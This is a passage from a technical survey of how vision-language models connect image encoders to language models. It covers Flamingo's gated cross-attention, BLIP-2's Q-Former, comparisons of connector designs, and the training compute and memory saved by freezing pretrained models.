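Most of Frozen's score came from the language model guessing from the text alone. Adding the image raised the score by 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 points with four. Fine-tuning the language model lowered the score, probably because 3 million captions are a tiny and narrow dataset compared with its original training text. Training on VQAv2 as well raised Frozen's score to 48.4%, still far below the 73.8% of Oscar, a fusion model.

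Frozen could also use facts it had learned only from text. Conceptual Captions replaces proper names with general words such as "person", so Frozen could not have learned from its captions who invented the airplane. Given a photograph of an airplane and two examples naming the inventors of other objects, Frozen answered that the Wright brothers had invented it, although such answers sometimes took several attempts. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, Frozen scored 12.6% with four examples, compared with 6.6% when it used a language model of 400 million parameters.

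In the most demanding test, the prompt showed pictures of two kinds of object, labelled with the made-up words "dax" and "blicket", and Frozen had to label a new picture. It was right 53.4% of the time after one picture of each kind and 58.9% after five, compared with 50% for guessing between the two words. With five made-up words, it did barely better than chance. Frozen showed that the approach could work, but it interpreted images poorly.

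### Flamingo: 64 visual tokens and gated layers

Flamingo kept the language model frozen but used a much better image encoder, more visual tokens and far more data. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, built it in three sizes around DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. The largest has 80 billion parameters:

| Component | Parameters | Trained with Flamingo? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla language model | 70 billion | No |
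| Image encoder | 0.4 billion | No |
| Perceiver Resampler | 0.2 billion | Yes |
| Gated cross-attention layers | 10 billion | Yes |

Flamingo's image encoder is a convolutional network that DeepMind first trained with CLIP's contrastive loss, on ALIGN's data and 312 million image-text pairs with longer captions. Flamingo uses the grid of features from the encoder's last stage instead of the single vector that the contrastive loss compares.

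The size of this grid depends on the image, and a video has one grid for each sampled frame. The Perceiver Resampler, a six-layer transformer, turns any number of these features into 64 visual tokens. Its 64 learned queries attend to the image features through cross-attention, much like those in CoCa's attentional pooler. Because the number of tokens is fixed, the next step takes the same amount of computation for a photograph as for a video.

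Where Frozen puts its visual tokens in front of the text, Flamingo inserts new layers into the language model, one before every seventh original layer in the largest version. Let h be the current vectors of the text tokens and z the visual tokens. Each new block computes

h′ = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, z)

h″ = h′ + tanh(β) · FeedForward(h′)

and passes h″ to the next frozen layer. The text tokens supply the queries. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token separately.

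Each block learns its own gates, the numbers α and β, starting from 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, both added terms vanish at first and h″ = h, so on the first training step Flamingo computes exactly what Chinchilla would compute from the text alone. Without gates, the new layers would add the output of random weights to the vectors entering the frozen layers, which cannot adapt.

A block can start learning while its gate is closed. The slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so α receives a gradient immediately, and the cross-attention weights receive one once α has moved. At α = 0.1, the block adds about a tenth of the cross-attention output. In the smallest Flamingo, the gates at all 24 layers opened quickly during training.

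A Flamingo prompt may contain many images, but each text token attends only to the 64 visual tokens of the most recent image. Information about earlier images reaches the token indirectly, through the text that followed them. Flamingo's training sequences contained at most five images each, but the model could use 32 in a prompt.

### Learning from whole web pages

Captioned images are not much like a prompt with several solved examples, so DeepMind collected M3W, a dataset of 43 million web pages with the images left in their original places among the text. Each M3W training example is a random stretch of 256 tokens with up to five images. Flamingo also trained on ALIGN's data, a separate set of 312 million image-text pairs with longer captions, and 27 million short videos with descriptions. None of the four datasets was labelled for machine learning. Training uses the usual captioning loss,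 summed over the datasets with weights of 1.0 for the web pages, 0.2 for each set of image pairs and 0.03 for the videos.

It is often unclear which image on a web page a sentence describes, because text such as "This is my dog!" may appear above or below the picture. During training, the text on each page was randomly set to attend to either the previous image or the next one, which worked slightly better than always using the same direction.

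### Examples as a statement of the task

After this training, a user can set Flamingo a task by showing it what the answers look like. A captioning prompt with two examples has this form:

| Image | Text |
|---|---|
| A cat | Output: This is a cat wearing sunglasses. |
| Some elephants | Output: Three elephants walking in the savanna. |
| The new picture | Output: |

The model continues the text after the last "Output:". The prompt contains no instruction, so only the examples show that the user wants a caption and how long it should be. For questions, the text beside each picture has the form "Question: … Answer: …". Text now specifies the task as well as carrying the output, whereas SimVLM had been unreliable when text specified the task.

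Alayrac and colleagues tested the model on 16 tasks with images and videos. These are some of the results for the largest version:

| Test | "Zero-shot" | 4 examples | 32 examples | Best earlier fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 56.3% | 63.1% | 67.6% | 80.2% |
| OKVQA | 50.6% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 54.4% |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 | 143.3 |
| VizWiz, questions from blind users | 31.6% | 39.6% | 49.8% | 57.2% |
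| TextVQA, questions about text in images | 35.0% | 36.5% | 37.9% | 54.7% |

The prompts behind the "zero-shot" column give the model more help than zero-shot transfer normally allows. They contain two answers from the task, without their pictures, because the model needs some indication of the format. With only one answer, it tended to produce something similar to that answer.

With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned models, which had trained on thousands of examples or more, on six of the 16 tasks. Two of the six, including OKVQA, were among the five tests DeepMind had used to make design decisions, so the other four are better evidence. The smallest Flamingo scored 49.2% on VQAv2 without solved examples, about 20 points more than Frozen, although its language model was one-fifth the size. The two scores come from different parts of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain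 so large a gap. Better image features and much more data evidently mattered more than a larger language model.

Adding examples to the prompt helped less and less, and performance levelled off soon after 32. One explanation, which Alayrac and colleagues take from research on text-only models, is that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it can already do, rather than teach it a new one. Fine-tuning raised the VQAv2 score further, to 82.0%.

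Flamingo was worse than its own image encoder at classifying images. Used like CLIP, the encoder reached 77.9% on ImageNet. Flamingo reached 66.4% with 16 random examples in the prompt, and 77.3% in its best set-up, which used the examples most similar to each test image from a pool of 5,000 labelled images. Flamingo also sometimes gave answers that were plausible given the question but wrong for the image, which is the same reliance on text that the blind control had shown in Frozen.

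### What the ablations show

DeepMind retrained the smallest Flamingo with one change at a time and tested each version with four examples per prompt. The overall score averages the scores on five tests, each expressed as a percentage of the best published result.

| Change | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| No web pages with images | 53.4 |
| No image-text pairs | 60.9 |
| No gates | 66.5 |
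| Text attends to all earlier images | 63.5 |
| Language model trained as well | 62.7 |
| Language model trained as well, with its original text data added | 68.6 |

The web pages mattered most, but more for captioning than for visual question answering. Without them, the COCO captioning score fell from 86.5 to 54.1, while VQAv2 accuracy fell only from 55.8% to 52.7%. The test used prompts with four examples, which resemble web pages with several pictures, so it favors this kind of data. In *NVLM*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) later found that two public datasets of such pages made almost no difference to NVIDIA's models, even with few-shot prompts. They suspect that the public datasets need better filtering.

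Removing the gates lowered the overall score by 4.2 points and made training unstable. Training the language model lowered it by 8 points, mostly because of losses in question answering. OKVQA accuracy fell from 42.1% to 33.7%, while the score for describing videos rose slightly. This pattern suggests that the model was forgetting what it had learned from text. Mixing in the original text data prevented most of the loss, but freezing the language model still worked better and required less computation.

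### Cross-attention or visual tokens in the input?

Frozen and Flamingo differ in too many ways to show which method of connecting images to a language model is better. Frozen adds visual tokens to the input sequence, and every layer processes them together with the words. This needs few new parameters, but each image lengthens the sequence. Flamingo keeps only text in the sequence and adds cross-attention layers that give the model access to image features. This keeps the sequence short, but the new layers can be very large. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding about 100 billion parameters of cross-attention to a language model of 405 billion.

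Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, compared the designs while developing Hugging Face's Idefics2. Both versions used the same language model, image encoder and amount of data. The researchers first froze the two pretrained models, then adapted them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices that are added to them. The scores are averages over four tests:

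| Pretrained models | Cross-attention | Visual tokens in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Adapted with LoRA | 67.3 | 69.5 |

With the pretrained models frozen, cross-attention has an advantage because its new layers add many more trainable parameters, 1.3 billion more in this comparison. A small captioning experiment in *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) also favoured cross-attention when the language model stayed fixed. Once the language model can adapt, its existing layers can learn to process visual tokens, and the extra layers no longer give cross-attention an advantage. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) notes that the Idefics2 comparison did not measure whether this adaptation harmed performance on text-only tasks.

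Dai and colleagues made the comparison at a larger scale, training the language model in every version. They also built a hybrid that puts a small version of the whole picture in the input sequence and uses cross-attention for detailed sections of it. The accuracy figures are for models with 72 billion parameters, and the training speeds for versions with 34 billion:

| Design | Images per second in training | VQAv2 | ChartQA | DocVQA |
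|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens in the input | 28.8 | 85.4% | 86.0% | 92.6% |
| Cross-attention | 50.6 | 85.2% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Hybrid | 36.2 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The designs were equally good on everyday photographs, but cross-attention was almost ten points worse on scanned documents. It trained much faster because the other design adds 1,792 tokens to the input sequence for a detailed image, on top of 1,024 tokens of text.

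Flamingo's resampler would have made document reading harder still. Dai and colleagues left it out because mixing image features into a fixed set of tokens can lose information about where each piece of text was. But Laurençon and colleagues had found that reducing 729 visual tokens to 64 raised the average score on their four tests by 8.5 points with frozen models. Only one of those tests focused on reading text, which may explain the disagreement.

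The gap between the designs may be smaller than in these results. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained both designs with a 2-billion-parameter language model and found cross-attention only about 1.5 points worse on average, with larger losses on charts and infographics. Cross-attention may do worse partly because it never updates the image vectors, whereas visual tokens in the input change from layer to layer. In a smaller test, updating the image vectors improved document and chart reading by 2.4 points but required much more memory during training.

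Böhle and colleagues also simulated live video captioning, in which new frames keep arriving. Cross-attention handled 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for visual tokens in the input, and used about a fifth of the memory. Cross-attention needs only the latest frame, while the other design keeps every earlier frame in memory.

Most recent models nevertheless put visual tokens in the input, as BLIP-2 did in 2023. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts two of them, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, with Llama 3.2, which uses cross-attention. Google's Gemma 3 turns each image into 256 visual tokens in the prompt. The related T5Gemma 2 has features of both designs, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder processes the visual tokens together with the prompt, and each decoder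 layer then attends to the encoder's output and the text written so far in a single operation.

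## BLIP-2: a small trained bridge between two frozen models (2023)

Flamingo added 10 billion parameters to connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li et al., 2023), from the Salesforce group that had built BLIP, instead trained a 188-million-parameter module called the Q-Former and left both large models unchanged.

Freezing both models makes them harder to connect. The LLM was trained only on text and its weights can't adapt to the image encoder's vectors, so the bridge must convert those vectors into input the LLM can use. Frozen and Flamingo trained their new parts only with the language model's loss on text about the image. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is too weak a signal on its own, so they first train the Q-Former without an LLM.

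### From 257 image features to 32

The Q-Former (Querying Transformer) starts from 32 learned vectors, called queries, of 768 numbers each. The queries are the same for every picture. They exchange information through self-attention in each block, and in every other block they also draw on the frozen encoder's image features through cross-attention. The last block outputs 32 vectors, called Z, which represent the picture.

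CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each of 256 patches and one for the whole picture. That makes 263,168 numbers, while the Q-Former's output, Z, has 24,576, less than a tenth as many. Z still has 32 vectors when a picture has more patches. This bottleneck is deliberate. Because the Q-Former can't pass everything on, it has to learn during training which visual information matters for text.

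During stage one, the Q-Former also processes captions. It has one transformer for the queries and one for the text, which share their self-attention layers. These layers start from BERT's weights, while the cross-attention layers start from random values. Since queries and words pass through the same self-attention layers, a mask has to control which can attend to which.

### Stage one: three losses with three masks

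Stage one uses BLIP's contrastive, matching and captioning losses, each with its own mask:

| Loss | Queries attend to | Words attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Queries | Words |
| Captioning | Queries | Queries and earlier words |
| Matching | Queries and words | Queries and words |

The contrastive loss compares the caption's embedding t with each of the 32 output vectors and keeps the highest similarity:

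s(image, caption) = maxₖ sim(zₖ, t)

One query that captures what the caption describes is therefore enough for a match. Queries and words can't attend to each other here, since that would let the queries copy the caption into Z and match it without using the picture. The wrong captions come from the same batch, which holds 2,320 pairs with ViT-L. BLIP kept a queue of stored embeddings to get enough wrong captions, but BLIP-2 doesn't need one because its frozen image encoder lets more pairs fit on each GPU.

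In captioning, the model predicts "dog" after "a brown" using only those two words and the 32 queries. The words can't access the image features directly, so all the visual information has to pass through the queries. The queries can't attend to the words, because otherwise they would leak the word the model has to predict.

In image-text matching, the model receives the caption as input and predicts whether it fits the image, so all queries and words can attend to each other without revealing the answer. A linear classifier scores each of the 32 query outputs, and the model averages the scores. Li and colleagues chose the mismatched pairs the same way as in BLIP.

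The Q-Former can already search for images after this stage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on COCO together with the larger of their two image encoders, and it found the right image for 68.3% of captions, compared with 65.1% for BLIP. Removing the captioning loss during fine-tuning lowered BLIP-2's figure to 67.2%.

### Stage two: the picture as a soft prompt

For stage two, Li and colleagues connected the Q-Former to a frozen LLM. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps each output vector to the width of the LLM's word embeddings, and the results go in front of the text:

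[Wz₁ + b, …, Wz₃₂ + b, e(y₁), …, e(y_L)]

Here e(y) is the ordinary embedding of text token y. The 32 visual tokens act as a soft prompt, which consists of learned vectors instead of words. This is Frozen's method with 32 embeddings instead of two. Training adjusts only the linear layer and the Q-Former.

Li and colleagues tried two families of LLM. Meta's OPT, a decoder trained on ordinary text, predicts the whole caption. Google's FlanT5 has an encoder and a decoder, and had already been trained to follow written instructions. During BLIP-2's training, FlanT5's encoder receives the visual tokens and the first part of each caption, and its decoder predicts the rest.

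Both stages used BLIP's 129 million images with an updated version of its caption cleaning. BLIP generated ten captions for each web image, CLIP ranked them together with the original text, and the top two became training data.

A user can then type a request after the visual tokens, such as "Question: … Short answer:". BLIP-2 can work from the request alone, whereas Flamingo needed examples to show what kind of answer the user wanted. Li and colleagues also show BLIP-2 discussing a picture and telling a story based on one, but these selected examples don't measure how reliably it follows requests.

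### Better than Flamingo at seeing, worse at knowing

Li and colleagues tested BLIP-2 on visual questions without training it on any answers. ViT-L is CLIP's encoder, and ViT-g is a larger one from EVA-CLIP, a later contrastive model:

| Model | Trained parameters | All parameters | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-9B | 1.8 billion | 9.3 billion | 51.8% | 44.7% |
| Flamingo-80B | 10.2 billion | 80 billion | 56.3% | 50.6% |
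| BLIP-2, ViT-L, OPT 2.7B | 104 million | 3.1 billion | 49.7% | 30.2% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-g, OPT 2.7B | 107 million | 3.8 billion | 52.3% | 31.7% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-g, OPT 6.7B | 108 million | 7.8 billion | 52.6% | 36.4% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L, FlanT5-XL | 103 million | 3.4 billion | 62.3% | 39.4% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-g, FlanT5-XL | 107 million | 4.1 billion | 63.0% | 40.7% |
| BLIP-2, ViT-g, FlanT5-XXL | 108 million | 12.1 billion | 65.0% | 45.9% |

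The best BLIP-2 model beat the largest Flamingo by 8.7 points on VQAv2, with a total size less than a sixth of Flamingo's. Replacing either frozen model with a stronger one raised the score. Switching to ViT-g added 2.6 points with OPT and 0.7 with FlanT5-XL, and larger LLMs scored higher than smaller ones of the same family.

The choice of LLM family mattered far more. FlanT5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 10.4 points higher than OPT 6.7B with the same image encoder. Li and colleagues credit FlanT5's instruction training, although FlanT5 also differs from OPT in architecture. With OPT, BLIP-2 never beat Flamingo-9B by more than a point and stayed below Flamingo-80B. Much of the headline result therefore comes from FlanT5, which the Q-Former made usable with little training compute. BLIP-2 also trained on human-written captions from COCO, the source of VQAv2's photographs, while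 Flamingo used no such labelled data.

On OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, Flamingo-80B beat BLIP-2 by 4.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that Flamingo's language model, with 70 billion parameters, holds more knowledge than FlanT5-XXL, with 11 billion. Other results fit this explanation. Moving from FlanT5-XL to FlanT5-XXL added 5.2 points on OKVQA but only 2.0 on VQAv2, and moving to the larger OPT added 4.7 points on OKVQA and 0.3 on VQAv2. But size can't be the only factor, because Flamingo-9B, whose language model has about 7 billion parameters, beat BLIP-2 with OPT 6.7B by more than eight points on OKVQA.

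### 188 million or 108 million trained parameters?

*BLIP-2* gives two counts of its trained parameters. It reports 54 times fewer than Flamingo, which is the ratio of Flamingo's 10.2 billion to the 188 million in the whole Q-Former. Its detailed results list only 103 to 108 million.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it roughly matches the number of parameters that only process text. In a transformer of BERT's size, the text branch's feed-forward layers have about 57 million parameters and its word embeddings about 24 million. Stage two doesn't need either, because the LLM handles the text, and subtracting them from 188 million leaves 107 million. The larger number is a fairer count for the full procedure, since stage one trains everything.

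For the fine-tuned models, Li and colleagues also trained the image encoder, which raised the number of trained parameters to about 1.2 billion. Fine-tuned on VQAv2, BLIP-2 reached 82.2%, about the same as Flamingo's 82.0%. In this version the Q-Former also received the question, so that its queries could attend to the relevant parts of the image. InstructBLIP later extended this idea to instructions.

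### Skipping stage one

Li and colleagues also trained the Q-Former with stage two alone. Zero-shot accuracy on VQAv2 was much lower with both kinds of LLM, and with OPT it kept falling as training went on, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Because the LLM's weights were frozen, the decline must have come from what the Q-Former passed to it.

The BLIP-2 paper compares the version without the first training stage to Flamingo's resampler, which also learns only from the language model's loss. Flamingo worked well without a separate first stage, but it had more data, and the new layers inside its language model could help interpret the visual tokens. The ablation is good evidence that a small bridge into an unchanged LLM benefits from learning about images and text beforehand, but it doesn't show that every connector needs this.

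### No benefit from examples in the prompt

Flamingo's answers improved when the prompt contained solved examples, but BLIP-2's did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which each sequence had only one image-caption pair, so the model never had to relate several pairs to each other.

Apple's experiments support this. In *MM1* (2024), McKinzie, Gan and colleagues varied the proportions of captioned images and web pages containing several images. When at least half of the data came from web pages, the average score with eight examples in the prompt stayed above 61%. Without web pages, it fell to 45%. For prompts without examples, captioned images worked better, and increasing their share raised the score from 25.8% to 39.3%.

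Frozen complicates the explanation because it was also trained on single pairs, yet examples improved its results. Most of that gain also appeared in the blind control, which suggests that the examples mainly taught Frozen the expected form of an answer. FlanT5 may have had less to gain from examples because it already gave short answers when asked.

### Was the Q-Former needed?

Learned queries were a reasonable choice in 2023, since Alayrac and colleagues had found that Flamingo's resampler outperformed both a plain transformer and an MLP (a small network of linear layers with a non-linear function between them). Other researchers could also reuse the trained Q-Former. MiniGPT-4, for example, kept it frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, as the survey *Connector-S* (2025) describes.

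The Q-Former's main weakness turned out to be preserving where things are in the image. Each learned query can combine information from anywhere in the image, so the model has to learn from data how to keep track of location. A linear layer or MLP avoids this problem because it converts each patch separately, and every visual token keeps a known position.

*Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six tasks about the positions of objects. It compared a resampler, a linear layer and a new module, the C-Abstractor, which uses convolutions to combine neighbouring patches. With 144 visual tokens, the resampler averaged 43.9 and the C-Abstractor 53.5. With 256 tokens, the resampler averaged 45.6, the linear layer 52.6 and the C-Abstractor 56.3. In one photograph, the resampler attended mostly to a man and largely missed the meals, cups and people around him.

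Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeCo*, tested a Q-Former directly. They kept the image encoder, the LLM and the data the same and changed only the connector. RefCOCO tests locating objects, and TextVQA tests reading text:

| Connector | Visual tokens | VQAv2 | RefCOCO | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 576 | 74.9% | 46.9% | 58.4% |
| Average pooling, then linear | 144 | 74.0% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
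| C-Abstractor | 144 | 70.9% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| Q-Former | 144 | 65.6% | 15.1% | 50.7% |

Averaging neighbouring patches, which requires no trained parameters, beat the Q-Former by more than eight points on VQAv2 and almost tripled its score on RefCOCO. Yao and colleagues attribute this to "double abstraction", in which the Q-Former first reduces the picture to a few objects and attributes, and the LLM then has to extract what it needs from that summary. In one example, the description mentioned a remote control with purple and red buttons. The Q-Former's outputs had lost the colours, so the LLM attended to the wrong part of the picture. It found the right remote when the patches were averaged instead.

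This did not test the complete BLIP-2 method, since the Q-Former had only two layers, initialised from BLIP-2's weights, and all the models trained on about 1.2 million examples. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on a similar amount of data in *To Preserve or To Compress* and also found the Q-Former worst. On questions about details in 336-by-336-pixel images, it scored 54.1%, against 59.4% for average pooling and 66.4% for an MLP with four times as many tokens. Its training loss also fell more slowly than the other connectors' did. Lin and colleagues warn that the ranking might change with far more data, since InstructBLIP had trained its Q-Former on about 130 million examples.

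*MM1*, by McKinzie and colleagues, reports similar results. Drawing on a collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs, it compared average pooling, pooling with learned queries, and the C-Abstractor, and found none clearly better than the others. More visual tokens and higher image resolution helped with all three, and after instruction tuning the connectors performed almost identically at the highest settings. The learned queries formed a simpler module than the Q-Former but could mix information from different places just as freely. With enough data, that freedom seems to do little harm.

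A newer comparison, by Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, used a current encoder and LLM, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3. Their MLP first joins the features of neighbouring patches into one long vector, then maps it to a single token. They compared it with a resampler that produced the same number of tokens and averaged the scores on eight tests:

| Reduction in tokens | Training examples | Resampler | MLP |
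|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 million | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| 4 times | 8 million | 66.6 | 73.3 |
| 16 times | 4 million | 67.5 | 68.2 |
| 16 times | 8 million | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 times | 16 million | 72.1 | 72.5 |

The MLP always scored higher, but only slightly when the connector had to discard most of the tokens, because merging 16 patches into one blurs the layout anyway. Fang and colleagues suggest that more data also narrows the gap, but the evidence is mixed. At the milder compression, doubling the data widened the gap from 3.3 to 6.7 points.

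All the comparisons that favoured simpler connectors also trained the LLM, which could therefore learn to extract useful information from patch features. BLIP-2's LLM was frozen and couldn't adapt in this way. The Idefics2 experiments by Laurençon and colleagues support this distinction, because a resampler with 64 tokens improved the average score when the pretrained models were frozen. Doubling the number of tokens to 128 brought no further gain. None of these studies compared a Q-Former trained through both of BLIP-2's stages with an MLP, using equal data and a frozen LLM. The Q-Former may well have been a good way to connect an image encoder to a frozen LLM, but a poor choice once designers began training the LLM too.

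### Why the MLP became the usual choice

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple connector needs little training data. LLaVA-1.5, the model it introduced, passes all 576 patch features through a two-layer MLP that was first trained on 558,000 image-caption pairs, while BLIP-2 used 129 million images. On VizWiz's questions from blind users, LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.6%, and a BLIP-2 with an LLM of the same size scored 19.6%. Only part of this gap can be due to the connector, because LLaVA-1.5 also used higher-resolution images and trained its LLM on instructions. In a more controlled comparison, replacing LLaVA's original linear layer with the MLP raised the score on GQA, another question-answering test, from 46.8% to 47.3%.

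By 2025, MLPs were the most common connectors, according to *Mordal* (2025). They don't need a separate training stage with three losses, they learn from little data, and they keep the image's layout, which a model needs to read documents or locate objects. But they give the LLM more tokens to process. Lin and colleagues took 23 hours to train a model with an MLP that produced 1,024 visual tokens from each 448-by-448-pixel image, and 9.4 hours to train one with a C-Abstractor that produced 144. The number of tokens affects speed much more than the type of connector does. In the *Honeybee* experiments, a training step took about 2.3 seconds with 144 tokens and about 3.1 with 256, whether the connector was a resampler or a C-Abstractor.

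Many designers therefore shorten the visual sequence by merging neighbouring patches. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL joins the features of four adjacent patches before its MLP, as *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes. Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to 256 visual tokens, then applies a linear layer, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*.

Learned queries remain in use where a short sequence matters most. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* notes that 64 tokens are enough for most tasks, but not for reading a lot of text. It cites MiniCPM-V 2.6, which kept a resampler with 64 queries and added information about each patch's position. The redesigned resampler in *MS-Resampler* (2026) did better on average than the other connectors tested with 144 tokens. It kept, on average, more than 99% of the scores of a model without compression.

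## What freezing the large models saves and what it costs

BLIP-2's largest version has 12.1 billion parameters, and its second training stage updates only 108 million of them. Freezing the rest reduces the computation needed for training, but not by a factor of a hundred, because running the frozen LLM still accounts for most of the computation in every step.

### Counting operations

Nearly all the computation in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Suppose a layer with weights W turns an input x into an output y = Wx. For each token, training involves up to three calculations with these weights:

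1. The forward pass computes Wx. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter.
2. The backward pass computes how the loss L depends on the layer's input, ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ(∂L/∂y), so that earlier layers can learn. This takes another 2 operations.
3. The backward pass also computes how the loss depends on the weights, ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)xᵀ, so that the layer itself can learn. This takes 2 more.

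Full training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. A frozen LLM behind a trained connector still takes 4, because the gradient that trains the connector must pass back through every LLM layer. A frozen image encoder takes only 2, since nothing before the connector needs a gradient. Attention between tokens adds to these figures, especially in long sequences.

Consider a LLaVA-type model with an image encoder of 0.3 billion parameters and an LLM of 7 billion. One training example has 576 visual tokens and, say, 100 text tokens:

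| | LLM, trillion operations | Image encoder, trillion operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 28.4 | 1.04 | 29.4 |
| Encoder frozen | 28.4 | 0.35 | 28.7 |
| Both frozen | 18.9 | 0.35 | 19.3 |

Freezing the encoder saves about 2%, and freezing both the encoder and the language model saves a third. Timings from the smallest Flamingo roughly agree with this. A training step took 1.74 seconds with the language model frozen and 2.42 seconds with it trained, a saving of 28%.

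A frozen encoder also gives the same output for the same picture, so a developer can run it once per picture and store the features. At two bytes per number, 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers take up 1.2 megabytes per picture. But the stored features can only be reused if the pictures don't change. BLIP-2 crops and flips its training images at random, so it has to run the encoder again each time.

### Memory

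The saving in memory is much larger. A common set-up with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes for each trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. Freezing the 11 billion parameters of FlanT5-XXL, BLIP-2's largest LLM, reduces the total from 176 gigabytes to 22, which fits on one of the 40-gigabyte GPUs that Salesforce used. Li and colleagues found that storing the frozen weights in 16-bit rather than 32-bit precision did not hurt performance.

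These figures leave out the intermediate results of the forward pass. Training with a frozen LLM still has to store many of them, because the backward pass needs them. CLIP's training, which updated every weight, saved memory by recomputing some of these results instead of storing them, and by keeping Adam's averages in half precision.

### Reported training runs

| Model | Trained parts | Hardware | Time | Chip-days |
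|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest ResNet | Everything | 592 V100 GPUs | 18 days | 10,656 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Everything | 256 V100 GPUs | 12 days | 3,072 |
| CoCa | Everything | 2,048 TPUv4 chips | About 5 days | About 10,240 |
| Flamingo, 80 billion parameters | New layers and resampler | 1,536 TPU chips | 15 days | 23,040 |
| BLIP-2, largest version | Q-Former and linear layer | 16 A100 GPUs | Under 9 days | Under 144 |
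| Prism, 7 billion parameters | LLM and MLP connector | 8 A100 GPUs | Under 9 hours | Under 3 |

The last row shows a version of Prism as a substitute for LLaVA, which was also trained on eight A100s. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) built Prism to the same general design as LLaVA and trained this version on LLaVA-1.5's data.

Chip-days on different hardware are only roughly comparable. A V100 peaks at about 125 trillion half-precision operations per second, a TPUv4 at 275 trillion and an A100 at 312 trillion, but training runs reach only part of that speed, and the share varies. By peak speed alone, training CLIP's ViT-L/14 took the equivalent of about 1,230 A100-days, more than eight times as many as BLIP-2.

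The figures for the small runs also exclude the compute used to train the models they build on. LLaVA and the smaller versions of BLIP-2 start from CLIP's ViT-L/14, so the 3,072 chip-days in the second row also went into creating them. Training their LLMs took further compute that isn't in the table. For someone who can download the weights, though, the last column is close to the compute actually needed.

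Most of the difference in training compute between BLIP-2 and the earlier models comes from the number of examples, since freezing saves at most two-thirds of the operations for any part of the model. BLIP-2's batch sizes and step counts add up to about 540 million examples, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP and 33 billion for CoCa. Prism's LLM isn't frozen, yet its training run uses by far the least compute, because it trains on LLaVA-1.5's dataset, which has only about 1.2 million examples. Such small datasets are enough because the models build on ones that are already trained, whether or not the borrowed weights stay frozen.

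### Visual tokens at inference

Freezing does not reduce the computation needed to run the finished model. Inference involves only a forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter for each token. An LLM with 7 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to process 576 visual tokens, over 20 times as many as the image encoder needs to produce them. With BLIP-2's 32 tokens, the same LLM would need 0.45 trillion.

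Karamcheti and colleagues point out that doubling the height and width of an image produces four times as many patches, so attention between them takes 16 times as much computation. Raising the resolution from 224 pixels to 336 or 384 still improved their models significantly.

Some newer models let users choose how much to spend. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image encoder that can produce at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens per image. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, measured the effect of this choice in a model that builds on Gemma 4. It produces embeddings for search and classification instead of writing text. An intermediate version, trained with up to 280 tokens per image and 140 per video frame, had these scores:

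| Visual tokens per image or frame | Images | Videos | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50.9 | 46.3 | 51.6 |
| 140 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 63.6 |
| 280 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| 560 | 55.2 | 46.5 | 67.6 |

Increasing the token count from 280 to 560 clearly improved results on documents, where small print matters, but brought no overall gain on images. Video scores fell, and the researchers suspect that very long sequences spread the model's attention over too many tokens.

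### Freezing the image encoder

Karamcheti and colleagues reproduced LLaVA-1.5 and changed one design choice at a time, testing each version on 12 benchmarks. Training the image encoder along with the connector and LLM made results worse on almost all the benchmarks (p = 0.004), particularly those that involve locating objects. They suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that learning to write text may not preserve fine visual detail.

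They also tested LLaVA's preliminary stage, which trains only the connector. Skipping it slightly improved overall results and saved 20 to 25% of the training cost. BLIP-2 did much worse without its first stage, but its LLM stayed frozen throughout, while LLaVA's could adapt to the new connector.

The experiments with EmbeddingGemma 2 point the other way on the encoder:

| Gemma 4 image encoder | Images | Videos | Documents | Overall |
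|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 44.4 | 39.2 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
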